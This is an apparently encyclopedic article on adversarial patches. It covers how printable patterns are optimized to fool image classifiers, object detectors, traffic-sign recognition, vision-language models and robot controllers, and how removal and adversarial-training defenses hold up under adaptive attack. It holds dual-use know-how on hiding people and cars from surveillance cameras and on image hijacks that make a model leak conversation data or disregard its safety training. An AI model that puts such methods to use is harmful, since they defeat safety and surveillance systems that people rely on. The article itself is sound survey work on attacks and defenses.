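# Adversarial patches: printed patterns that make image classifiers give a chosen answer

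## How an adversarial patch is made, and what the 2017 experiments showed

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that covers part of an image and changes a machine-learning model's output. The attacker finds the pattern by numerical optimization, prints it and places it in a scene. A model that labels photographs of that scene then outputs a class the attacker chose in advance, such as "toaster", whatever else is in view. Brown, Mané and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) and presented it that year at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NIPS.

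### From pixels to a wrong answer

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and outputs a probability for every class on a fixed list. The class with the highest probability is its answer. Most of the classifiers in this section were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, in many small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error on labeled examples. The program calculates that direction from the gradient, so the procedure is called gradient descent.

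An attacker can run the same procedure on the image while keeping the parameters fixed. For each pixel, the gradient shows whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise the probability of the class the attacker wants. The attacker shifts all the pixels in those directions, recomputes the gradient and repeats. In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye starts with a photograph of a cat, and after 100 such steps Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, assigns a high probability to "guacamole". After every step, his program clips each pixel to within 2/255 of its original value, so the finished image looks the same as the original.

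In the usual kind of adversarial example, every pixel may change, but none by more than a small amount ε. A patch attack changes only the pixels inside one region, but it can give them any value.

A *threat model* is the set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. Brown and colleagues assume an attacker who controls only what appears in the region, does not know the scene, lighting or camera angle, and does not try to hide the patch from people. They argue that the patch need not be hidden because many systems run with nobody checking each input, and a person who notices the patch may take it for art. A patch that works in any scene is *universal*, so one person can make it once and post it online for others to print. It is also *targeted*, because it forces one chosen output, whereas an *untargeted* attack only has to produce a wrong one.

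How a patch is made also depends on what the attacker knows about the model. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters and usually makes the pattern using other models, in the hope that it will *transfer*, meaning that it also works on a model that wasn't used to make it.

### What earlier work supplied

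Until 2016, researchers had mostly fed adversarial images to models as digital files. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed them on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the cropped photographs to the classifier Inception v3. Their crudest attack, a single gradient step that moves every pixel value by 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, cut accuracy on the photographs to 36%, compared with 80% for photographs of unaltered images. Their most refined attack cut accuracy to 1% on digital images, but only to 60% on photographs of the prints. Kurakin and colleagues attributed this difference to the subtlety of the refined changes, which printing and photographing easily destroy. When they showed some prints to a phone app that ran a different model, its labels changed as well, an early case of black-box transfer with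 physical objects.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment and reported worse results for standard small-change attacks. Printing removed their effect unless the optimization included the distortions of the printer and camera.

In 2016, *Accessorize to a Crime*, by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, showed why small pixel changes are hard to reproduce in print. Defeating a face-recognition network digitally required changing the pixels of a face by 1.7 on average, but printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9. The researchers instead printed eyeglass frames, which cover about 6.5% of the image and whose colors could change by any amount. They added two penalties to the optimization: one for abrupt jumps between neighboring pixels, which a camera blurs, and a non-printability score, which grows as colors move away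 from those the printer can produce. Three of the researchers wore the frames in front of a camera and avoided recognition in at least 80% of images, although one needed larger frames to do so on one of the two networks. Impersonating a specific person was less reliable, with success rates from 16% to 100% depending on the wearer and the target. The attacks were white-box, and each pair of frames was designed for one wearer's face.

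The attack still depended on viewpoint, and it stops working when Athalye turns his guacamole cat by 22.5 degrees. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* with Expectation over Transformation (EOT). At every step of the optimization, the program draws random transformations (rotations, changes of size, shifts, brightness, noise), applies them to the current image, and follows the gradient of the average result. Over 1,000 test images, each under 1,000 random transformations, the classifier output the attacker's class 96.4% of the time on average. They then 3D-printed a turtle with an optimized surface. Of 100 photographs from various angles, Inception v3 labeled 82 "rifle" and 2 "turtle". It also labeled a baseball "espresso", the intended class, in 59 of 100 photographs.

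Athalye and colleagues also observed that handling a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the image. This is a drawback for someone trying to keep a turtle looking like a turtle. An attacker with no limit on the size of the change can use a wide range of transformations, which is part of why EOT suits patches so well.

Adversarial patches also build on *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), which described single, nearly invisible patterns that cause errors when added to most natural images. Those patterns alter every pixel, so they can't be placed in a scene as physical objects.

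### The objective, step by step

Brown and colleagues begin with a patch application operator, A(p, x, l, t). It takes a patch *p*, an image *x*, a location *l* and a transformation *t* such as a rotation or a change of size. It transforms the patch, pastes it over the image at that location, and returns the whole altered image. A mask lets the patch have any outline. The attack then looks for the patch *p* that reaches

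$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\,\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

In the formula, Pr(ŷ | A) is the probability the classifier gives the target class ŷ on the altered image. The attack averages the logarithm of this probability (the 𝔼) over images from a training set X, transformations from a distribution T and locations from a distribution L. The finished patch is the one with the highest average. Computing the average over every combination is infeasible, so each step uses a small random sample. The attack pastes the current patch into a few images at random positions, angles and sizes, computes the gradient with respect to the patch's pixels, adjusts those pixels, and then repeats the process with a new sample.

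Athalye and colleagues had averaged over views of one object. Also averaging over the background images *x* makes the patch universal, because a pattern that relied on one particular background would score badly on the others.

The logarithm strongly affects which patch the optimization produces. Suppose that in three placements the target class gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01. Raising the worst from 0.01 to 0.10 increases the mean natural logarithm by 0.77, while raising the best from 0.9 to 0.99 increases it by 0.03. Each probability rises by 0.09, so an objective without the logarithm would count the two changes as equal. Because the logarithm puts most of the available gain in the placements where the patch fails, the optimization produces a pattern that works tolerably in many positions instead of perfectly in a few. The objective only approximates the attacker's goal of making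 the target class the top answer. At a probability of 0.10 the target class will often not be the top answer, so the 0.77 improvement may not turn any failure into a success.

A disguised patch must also satisfy ‖p − p_orig‖∞ < ε, which keeps every pixel of the patch within ε of its value in an ordinary starting picture, p_orig. This is the same limit on pixel changes used in earlier attacks, applied only to the patch.

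### The experiments

Brown and colleagues used five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They made patches in three ways and compared them with a control.

| Patch | Models used to make it | Models used to test it |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, single model | one | the same one |
| White-box, ensemble | all five together | all five, with success averaged |
| Black-box | four together | the fifth |
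| Control | none (a picture of a toaster) | – |

For each patch size, a program pasted the patch at random positions into 400 randomly chosen test images and counted how often the classifier output the target class. Brown and colleagues give the results only as curves of success against size. Optimized patches did far better than the picture of a real toaster. At equal size, that picture hides as much of the scene as a patch does, so neither hiding part of the scene nor showing a toaster is enough to explain the patches' success.

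The patches have to be fairly big. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, read the curves as showing that a white-box patch must cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time, and that a disguised one must cover about 35%. To disguise the patch, Brown and colleagues departed slightly from their own formula, penalizing the patch's overall distance from a tie-dye pattern and cutting it to the shape of a peace sign. They report that the disguised patch kept much of its power.

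The best-known result is a pair of photographs. The first shows a banana and a notebook on a table, and VGG16 classifies it as "banana" with 97% confidence. In the second, a printed sticker is added to the table, and VGG16 outputs "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker came from the ensemble attack, and VGG16 was one of the five models in the ensemble, so this is a physical white-box attack. The result is a demonstration, backed by a video, with no count of how many physical attempts succeeded or failed.

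The printed patch was weak against a model that had not been used to make it. Brown and colleagues tried it on Demitasse, a third-party image-recognition app for phones, and found some transfer, but only when the patch filled a significant fraction of the picture. They suggest this may be because they had not restricted the patch to printable colors, as Sharif and colleagues had with the eyeglasses. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The 2017 paper has the least evidence for a printed patch against an unknown model, the case that would worry a system's operator most, because its black-box curves come from digital images and its banana photograph comes from a white-box attack. Differences between cameras can also strongly affect whether a physical patch keeps working, according to a review of later work in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*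 (2026).

The paper includes a sticker for readers to print, with advice to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. The patch's robustness is therefore limited, and EOT gives no reason to expect it to work at angles that were never sampled in training. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that includes a version of the attack in *art.attacks.evasion*, the default maximum rotation is 22.5 degrees.

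### Is the patch more "salient" than a real object?

Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch works because of how classifiers are trained. A photograph may contain several items, but the training data counts only one label as correct, so a network has to learn to pick out the most "salient" item. They argue that the optimization produces a pattern far more salient than anything in the real world.

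The premise about training data is partly right. Each ImageNet image has only one labeled category, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives the example of a picture labeled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. But the label often doesn't name the most prominent object. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), human annotators looked at 2,156 images with several objects, and for 650 of them the majority chose a main object other than the official one. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) explains that the label typically comes from the search query that retrieved the picture. A network trained on such labels has some reason to favor prominent objects, but "must learn" is too strong.

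Karmon and colleagues challenged the explanation more directly. Their patches were squares of 42 by 42 pixels in images of 299 by 299, about 2% of the area, placed near the corners to avoid the main object. They trained the patches much as in the 2017 work, with random images and random positions, but each step also lowered the score of whichever class currently ranked highest. They tested patches for 14 target classes in the bottom right corner of 100 new images. The target became the top answer in 74% of cases with ordinary pixel values, and in 89% when values could go beyond the range that an image file can store or a printer can reproduce. Results varied a good deal with the target. "Baseball" was easy to induce and "volcano" was hard, perhaps because a small square has room for a texture but not for the overall shape of a mountain.

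These patches worked on one known model, in digital images, and were trained without rotation or changes of size, so they are not evidence that a printed sticker could be so small. They do show that a patch can change the answer while the main object stays in full view. Still, covering the object makes a patch somewhat more effective. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025), Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi pasted a ready-made patch from the public collection *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) over about 5% of each image. Among images ResNet-50 had classified correctly without the patch, it got 39% wrong when the patch was placed at random and 46% wrong when the patch was placed to cover the object.

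To find the source of the network's error, Karmon and colleagues computed which pixel changes, anywhere in a patched image, would bring back the original class or remove the false one. They reasoned that if the patch were overwhelmingly salient, the changes should concentrate there, but often the changes did not. For a sports car that the network labeled "iPod" with 98% confidence, the changes strengthened the front of the car and its surroundings and left the patch almost untouched. Karmon and colleagues then searched 2,800 patched images for the 42-pixel square with the strongest changes. When they measured strength by the largest single change, that square overlapped the patch in fewer than 1% of cases. When they used the sum of changes, it overlapped the patch in about 5% of cases for patches with ordinary pixel values and in under 0.2% for the others. A square placed at random would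 overlap a corner patch about 2.7% of the time.

Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, treat this as invalidating the salience claim, but that goes too far. The patch is the only difference between the image the network gets right and the one it gets wrong, so the patch causes the error. The repair test, however, measures where a small change would do the most to undo that error. Small changes to a pattern that already has a very strong effect on the output could well make little difference.

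Other measurements favor Brown and colleagues' explanation. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) used Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap of the image regions that contribute most to a given output. An ordinary targeted patch covering 8% of the image accounted for 76% of the heatmap. In *Defending Against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that universal patches usually produce unusually large values in a network's deeper layers, which is roughly how a "much more salient" input should appear inside a network.

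But Subramanya and colleagues also added a term to the optimization that penalizes heat on the patch. The new patches received 7% of the heatmap, slightly less than their share of the area, and still produced the target class 78% of the time, down from nearly 100%. So a patch can work without being salient on this measure. The 2017 explanation probably describes the patches that optimization tends to find without this penalty, but it does not describe every patch that can change an answer.

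Brown and colleagues predicted from this that a model labeling each object in a scene separately would classify the patch as a toaster and label everything else correctly.

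## Patches against detectors, road signs, vision-language models and robots

The prediction was about object detectors, models that draw a box around each object in an image and label it. It held for the 2017 patch. In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) pasted the toaster patch into a photograph, and the detector Faster R-CNN still recognized everything else in it. But Brown and colleagues had optimized that patch to change a classifier's single answer. An attacker can instead optimize a patch against a detector's output and keep the rest of the method (random images, random placements, gradient steps on the patch's pixels) the same.

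### Making a detector miss everything

YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, divides an image into a grid, and each cell proposes several boxes. Every box has an objectness score, which estimates whether it contains any object, and a probability for each class. The program multiplies the two and drops boxes that score too low. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies them. Liu and colleagues say there are about 20,000 regions and argue that a patch made for a classifier can affect far fewer than that.

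To make their own patch, Liu and colleagues labelled every training image as if the patch were the only object in it, then adjusted the patch to bring the detector's output closer to those labels. Researchers score detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which falls when a detector misses objects, mislabels them or reports objects that aren't there. Square patches 20 or 40 pixels wide cut mAP from 75.1% to under 4% for Faster R-CNN, and from 65.7% to under 4% for YOLO. The result depended on the class they assigned to the patch, and with "boat" Faster R-CNN still scored 33.5%.

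Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, pointed out that Liu and colleagues had not limited the pixel values of these patches to the range that an image can contain, so nobody could have printed them. When Lee and Kolter added the limit and repeated the method on YOLOv3, mAP fell only from 40.9% to 26.8%. They suspect this is because the false labels used to train the patch contain only one box, in one grid cell, so a detector that finds the patch already matches the labels fairly well and is penalized little for finding everything else too.

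They used the true answer sheet instead and looked for the patch δ that makes the detector's error as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,t}\,\big[J(h(A(\delta, x, t)),\, y)\big]$$

As before, A pastes the transformed patch into the image x. The detector is h, the true boxes and labels are y, and J is the error that training normally reduces. Every grid cell that overlaps a real object now adds to J, and J grows most when the detector misses all the objects. A printable patch made this way cut mAP from 40.9% to 7.2% when the program kept only boxes with confidence of at least 0.5, and from 55.4% to 13.8% when it kept nearly all of them. The patch covered roughly 4% to 8% of the image, at random positions. Lee and Kolter also printed it on ordinary paper and held it up to a webcam, where it suppressed detections of other objects, though it had less influence on objects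 farther from it. They give no success rate for this test.

A patch in one corner of an image can remove a detector's box in another corner by lowering that box's score. This is possible because the detector processes the whole image in one pass, and each box's score depends on pixels from all over the picture. That dependence normally helps detection, since a road makes a car more likely.

A fall in mAP doesn't prove that this has happened, because phantom objects reported on the patch would also lower the score. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, therefore discarded false detections at the patch. They placed a universal patch in the top left corner, covering under 6% of the image, and used only images in which it didn't touch any object of the class under attack. The patch cut YOLOv2's mAP from 76.85% to 56.24%.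 In another test, with a separate patch for each image, plain white and random-noise squares did not lower accuracy. The 2017 prediction therefore fails when the attacker optimizes against a detector, although the effect on untouched objects was much smaller than the headline figures for DPatch would suggest. Saha and colleagues may also have underestimated the effect, because they attacked only the class probabilities, not the objectness score.

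### Hiding people and cars

An attack that makes a detector miss a real object is called a *hiding attack*. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed one for people: a printed board about 40 cm square, held in front of the body. They ran YOLOv2 over photographs of pedestrians and pasted the current patch onto the middle of every person it found, under random transformations as in EOT. The patch was then adjusted to reduce

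$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

The first two terms penalize unprintable colors and abrupt changes between pixels, and Sharif and colleagues had used both for their eyeglasses. The third is the highest objectness score in the image.

With this patch, YOLOv2 detected 26% of the people it had detected without one, compared with 87% when the patch was random noise. A patch made to lower the probability of "person" instead of the objectness score was much less effective, and YOLOv2 still detected 78%. That approach tends to make the detector classify the person as something else. One patch that combined the two scores looked like a teddy bear, and the detector classified it as one. All these figures come from patches added to images digitally. Thys and colleagues also filmed a person holding the printed board and report that it generally worked quite well when held in the right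 place, but they didn't count successes. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

Unlike a rigid board, a T-shirt creases as its wearer moves, and the usual EOT transformations don't include creasing. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) printed a checkerboard on a shirt, filmed a person moving in it, and matched the corners of the squares from frame to frame. They used these points to fit thin plate splines, smooth functions that give the distance each pixel shifts as the cloth deforms, and added such warps to the random transformations. Against YOLOv2, the finished pattern succeeded in 74% of video frames in digital tests and 57% as a real shirt. The patch by Thys and colleagues, printed on a shirt, reached 18%. A system that needs to detect a person in only one frame would therefore probably still detect the wearer.

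Face-recognition systems compare a photograph of a person with a stored one. In *AdvHat* (2019), Komkov and Petiushko optimized a paper sticker for a hat to lower the computed similarity between the wearer's two photographs. They had to model how the paper bends over the forehead.

In 2026 the artist Simon Weckert made a shirt with blurry green and pink shapes, optimized against YOLO running on his own camera. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) reports that the box labeled "person" vanished when he put the shirt in front of himself and came back when he pulled it away. This was one reporter's experience with software Weckert had chosen. Weckert made the shirt in response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a Berlin subway stop, but he says he cannot claim that it works on them, and the police won't say which software the cameras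 run. Weckert plans a new pattern for each new version of YOLO.

Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional, makes patterns under the name noRecognition. In August 2026, he and the video producers Donut Media drove a patterned Toyota Yaris past a Flock license-plate camera. He said afterwards, "We proved it was effective." TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) also reports that he claims to have run about 31 million tests and beaten all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried.

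Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that in Donut Media's video, the camera still detected the car when the pattern covered its body, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows too, which blocked the driver's view. Carscoops mentions no comparison with a plain wrap over the same windows, so it's hard to know how much of this was due to the pattern and how much to the hidden windows. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that he can beat single models but is still searching for one pattern that works across many.

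### Road signs and lanes

The best-known attack on a road sign is by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018). Their method, RP2, optimizes a pattern over photographs of a sign taken from various distances and angles, and uses a mask to confine the pattern to a few sticker-sized areas. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and their classifier output the wrong sign they had chosen in all of the laboratory photographs and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. This was a white-box attack on a research classifier, which only had to name a sign that someone had already located. According to Sharma and colleagues, Song and colleagues extended the method to detectors. They made the detector miss stop signs, and in an *appearing attack* they made it report signs that weren't there.

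An attacker can also optimize a patch to change a car's path. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2021), Sato, Shen and colleagues made a patch that looks like dirt on the road and causes a lane-centering system to steer the car sideways. The attack succeeded more than 97.5% of the time in 80 scenarios built from recorded drives.

Commercial cars are a harder test for patches because their software is secret. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They rebuilt RP2 and two later hiding attacks, SIB and FTE, and made each against two public detectors, which gave six patterns per type of sign. Two of the cars could recognize stop signs and three could recognize speed-limit signs, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern. The researchers tested each combination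 in three drives at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a parking structure.

The attack failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in all three for the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. Overall success was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had tested transfer mostly on research models. The rates in those papers did not predict which attacks would work. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, but never succeeded, while RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and produced one of the two successes. Each combination was run only three times, so some of the 28 that failed may still work occasionally. An attack that works 30% of the time would fail three times in a row about a third of the time.

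Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to what they call *spatial memorization*. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for at most about three seconds.

With such a memory, a car needs to recognize a sign only once on the way toward it. A hiding attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could register the sign, and an appearing attack only has to succeed at one. If the moments are independent, and the attack succeeds with probability *f* at each of *m* moments, the chances are

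$$P(\text{hiding}) = f^{\,m} \qquad\quad P(\text{appearing}) = 1-(1-f)^{m}$$

Over an approach of 20 moments, an attack that hides the sign with 90% success at each moment hides it the whole way only 12% of the time (0.9^20). A fake sign with just 10% success at each moment gets into the car's memory 88% of the time.

In practice, the attempts are not independent, because they share the same sticker, light and camera. If all 20 succeeded or failed together, the rates would go back to 90% and 10%. The true values probably lie in between, so the formula mainly shows the direction of the effect.

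Wang and colleagues applied a version of it to printed stop signs that they measured outdoors at distances up to 30 meters, this time in white-box attacks on research models:

| Attack | Average success per frame | Calculated success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hides the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 meters but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 meters, so a car that stores detections across frames would register the sign at close range.

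Memory can't be the whole explanation, because one of the four cars showed no sign of it and still resisted all six patterns, while the car that the attacks fooled has it. The slow driving may matter too. A car takes about 20 seconds to cover 45 meters at 5 miles an hour, and a little over 3 seconds at 30. By the researchers' formula, the slower car gets many more chances to register the sign, so hiding attacks might work better at road speed than they did on the rooftop.

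Appearing attacks, which use fake signs, may be a bigger problem than hiding attacks. The researchers tried only hiding attacks on the four cars, but they calculated success rates for both kinds for SIB in black-box attacks on research models. Hiding attacks succeeded 12.4% of the time and appearing attacks 64.2%.

### When the output is text or a movement

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written prompt and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and an attacker can raise it by changing the picture's pixels, just as Brown and colleagues raised the probability of "toaster". Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) call such pictures *image hijacks*. Theirs made a model produce text of the attacker's choice, reveal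 material from the user's conversation or disregard its safety training. They used digital images and an open model, so their results are only weak evidence about printed patterns in front of a camera.

Vision-language-action models control robots. They take a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the cup" and output a movement command, often seven numbers for a robot arm. Some models generate this command as a string of tokens, much as a language model generates text. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) describes patches optimized to disrupt an arm's movements or steer them in a chosen direction. In the worst cases, these white-box attacks cut the robot's success rate on simulated tasks to zero.

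In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) wanted a universal patch that also transfers to other models. They optimized the patch to push the model's features, its internal description of the image, as far as possible from those of the same image without the patch. The objective doesn't include a target movement. Two further terms draw the model's attention away from the words of the instruction and toward the patch, and make the patch's content clash with the instruction.

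The case for transfer rests on a similarity between models. If a linear map A* roughly converts the features of the model used for the attack into those of the target, then

$$\|\Delta g\| \;\geq\; \sigma_{\min}(A^{*})\,\|\Delta z\| - \varepsilon$$

Here Δz is the shift that the patch causes in the first model's features, and Δg is the shift in the target's. The factor σ_min is the smallest amount by which the map stretches any direction, and ε allows for whatever the map misses. A large enough shift in the first model guarantees some shift in the target. In the researchers' measurements, a linear map explained about 65% of the variation, so ε must account for a substantial remainder. If σ_min is close to zero, there is effectively no guarantee. The guarantee also applies to features, not movements, so evidence that the robot will fail has to come from experiments. Lu and colleagues tested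 the patch in simulation and on a physical robot, and report that it transferred across models, tasks and camera angles. Their attack is untargeted, so it aims only to make the robot fail at its task.

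## Defenses tested by attack: patch removal, adversarial training and choice of architecture

The simplest way to protect a model is to remove the patch before the model processes the image. An optimized pattern usually differs measurably from the rest of a photograph, so a program can look for that difference and erase the region where it appears. These defenses are mostly *empirical*, meaning that they are supported by tests against particular attacks rather than by a proof.

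### Finding the patch and erasing it

Hayes's digital watermarking (2018) was one of the first defenses against adversarial patches. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) explain in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that it uses the classifier's gradient to calculate how strongly each pixel affects the classification error, then masks out any unusually dense cluster of influential pixels. Hayes reported 63% accuracy on 400 ImageNet images carrying patches 42 pixels wide. The defense lowered clean accuracy, the share of unattacked images classified correctly, by 12 percentage points.

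Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, measured how sharply neighboring pixels differ, which doesn't depend on the classifier. Their program scales this difference, g, from 0 to 1 and picks out blocks of 15 by 15 pixels where it averages more than 0.1. In those blocks it multiplies each pixel by 1 − λg, with λ as high as 2.3, so sharp detail goes dark and smooth areas change little. Against 42-pixel patches made by Karmon and colleagues' method, the defense raised Inception v3's accuracy from 11.0% to 70.9%. Accuracy on images without patches fell from 75.6% to 71.1%.

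When Naseer and colleagues tested watermarking on 50,000 images, its accuracy was 52.8% on clean images and 67.7% on images with a 42-pixel patch. It probably did worse on clean images because it erases the most influential pixels, which are in the patch if there is one and in the main object otherwise.

In most of these tests, the attacker had optimized the patch against a classifier with no defense. Chiang and colleagues instead built an *adaptive attack*, designed with full knowledge of the defense, for each method. The masking step in watermarking has no usable gradient, so they ran the full defense on each image but calculated the gradient as if masking had left the image unchanged, a technique that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published in 2018. For local gradients smoothing, they calculated the gradient through the smoothing step.

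| Defense | Patch width (pixels) | Accuracy, ordinary attack | Accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradients smoothing | 42 | 78% | 14% |
| Local gradients smoothing | 60 | 71% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | 42 | 56% | 13% |
| Digital watermarking | 60 | 45% | 5% |

These attacks placed patches only in the corners of the image, so a less restricted attacker might do better still.

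Naseer and colleagues had also run an adaptive test, in which the attack succeeded on only 18% of 1,000 images, compared with 88% without the defense. But they used the approximate gradient, which carries no information about which pixels the smoothing will darken, so the low success rate may only show that the attack was weak. They also counted as successes only images that received the attacker's chosen label, whereas Chiang and colleagues counted any wrong answer.

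The general problem is easy to see in the attacker's objective. Write D for the defense, and the formula from 2017 becomes

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\,\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid D(A(p, x, l, t)))\big]$$

A patch that leaves a strong trace now scores badly because D erases it, so the optimization moves toward patterns that fool the classifier and stay under the detection threshold. A 42-pixel square in color has 5,292 adjustable values, which leaves a lot of room for such patterns. Subramanya and colleagues' patches, for example, worked without standing out on a heatmap. A trace is a good basis for a defense only if patches work much worse without it.

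### Removal defenses since 2025

Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026) designed *PatchBlock* to defend small devices such as those in cameras and robots. It measures how well the pixel values in each small window predict those in the windows around it, flags statistical outliers and reduces those windows to their main components. They report recovering up to 77% of a model's accuracy under the 2017 Google patch. Their threat model allows for an attacker who knows the defense, but the attacks they list are the Google patch, Karmon and colleagues' patches and the one by Thys and colleagues, all of which are years older than PatchBlock. The 77% figure therefore doesn't show how well the defense would work against a patch designed to evade it.

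Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, designed attacks against their own defense. The defense uses wavelets to measure image detail at several scales, blurs the regions where detail is unusually strong, and passes the result to a detector trained to withstand small adversarial changes. This is meant to ensure that an attacker who weakens the pattern to escape the blurring still has to fool the detector. Under adaptive attack, average precision was 21.73% better than with earlier defenses. Those defenses mostly do badly in such tests, so we can't tell from this figure how many people the detector still missed.

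The broadest comparison is *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine empirical defenses on 11 detectors, using 94 kinds of patch and 94,000 images. Without a defense, the average precision for detecting people was 30.7%. The best three defenses, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76%. Local gradients smoothing, which Chiang and colleagues had broken five years earlier, still reached 71.6%, so the old method looks nearly as good as the new ones against patches made without regard to the defense.

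The results changed when Zheng and colleagues used adaptive attacks. They easily bypassed SAC, which trains a network to outline patches, and defeated local gradients smoothing by adding a smoothness term to the attack. PAD resisted much better, which they attribute to its reliance on a large segmentation model that attackers have trouble optimizing through. This explanation is slightly worrying, because watermarking also had a step with no usable gradient and was later defeated. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, and in tests with printed patches it tended to mistake people for patches and erase them.

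Two other defenses, Zmask and Jedi, also resisted attack fairly well. Zmask looks for unusually strong activity inside the network, and Jedi looks for unusually high entropy (roughly, disorder) in the image. Patches that avoided these traces were much less effective. SAC barely changed the results for two kinds of natural-looking patch, but these patches were also weaker. Even with no defense, they left average precision above 71%, compared with 34% to 44% for three ordinary kinds.

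### Training on patches

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the image. At every training step, a program attacks the current model and then trains it on the attacked images:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\,\Big[\max_{p,\,l}\; J\big(f_\theta(A(p, x, l)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part looks for the patch p and location l that give the largest error J, and the outer part adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce that error. In the usual version, the inner attack changes every pixel by a small amount instead of adding a patch.

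Adversarial training usually uses small changes to the whole image, and this version doesn't carry over well to patches. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested it against digital simulations of Sharif and colleagues' eyeglasses. Even the best model got under 40% of faces right under strong attack, and its accuracy on unaltered images had dropped by about 20 points. Against stickers on stop signs, the best accuracy was under 50%. The same models did much better against the kind of changes they had trained on, so the poor results seem to come from a mismatch between the attacks used in training and those used in the test.

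Wu and colleagues therefore trained on *rectangular occlusion attacks*, in which the attacker may put a rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fill it with any pixel values. Finding the worst position by brute force takes a lot of computation, because a 42-pixel square fits into a 299-pixel image in 66,564 places. They developed two searches that need less computation, and report that in purely digital tests the resulting models were highly robust to the eyeglasses, the stop-sign stickers and the 2017 patch. The eyeglasses and stickers are not single rectangles, so the training seems to carry over to other shapes.

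The method takes much more computation than ordinary training because each step of the inner attack takes about as much as an ordinary training step. With the 7 or 50 attack steps that Wu and colleagues used for the usual version, training takes roughly 8 or 51 times as much computation, not counting any search over positions.

Resistance to patches of one size also does not guarantee resistance to larger ones. A model that resisted every possible rectangle of one size would resist any patch that fits inside it, because the smaller patch is equivalent to a full rectangle with some pixels left unchanged. The inner search finds strong patches but not provably the strongest, so testing is the only evidence of resistance even at the trained size.

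### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

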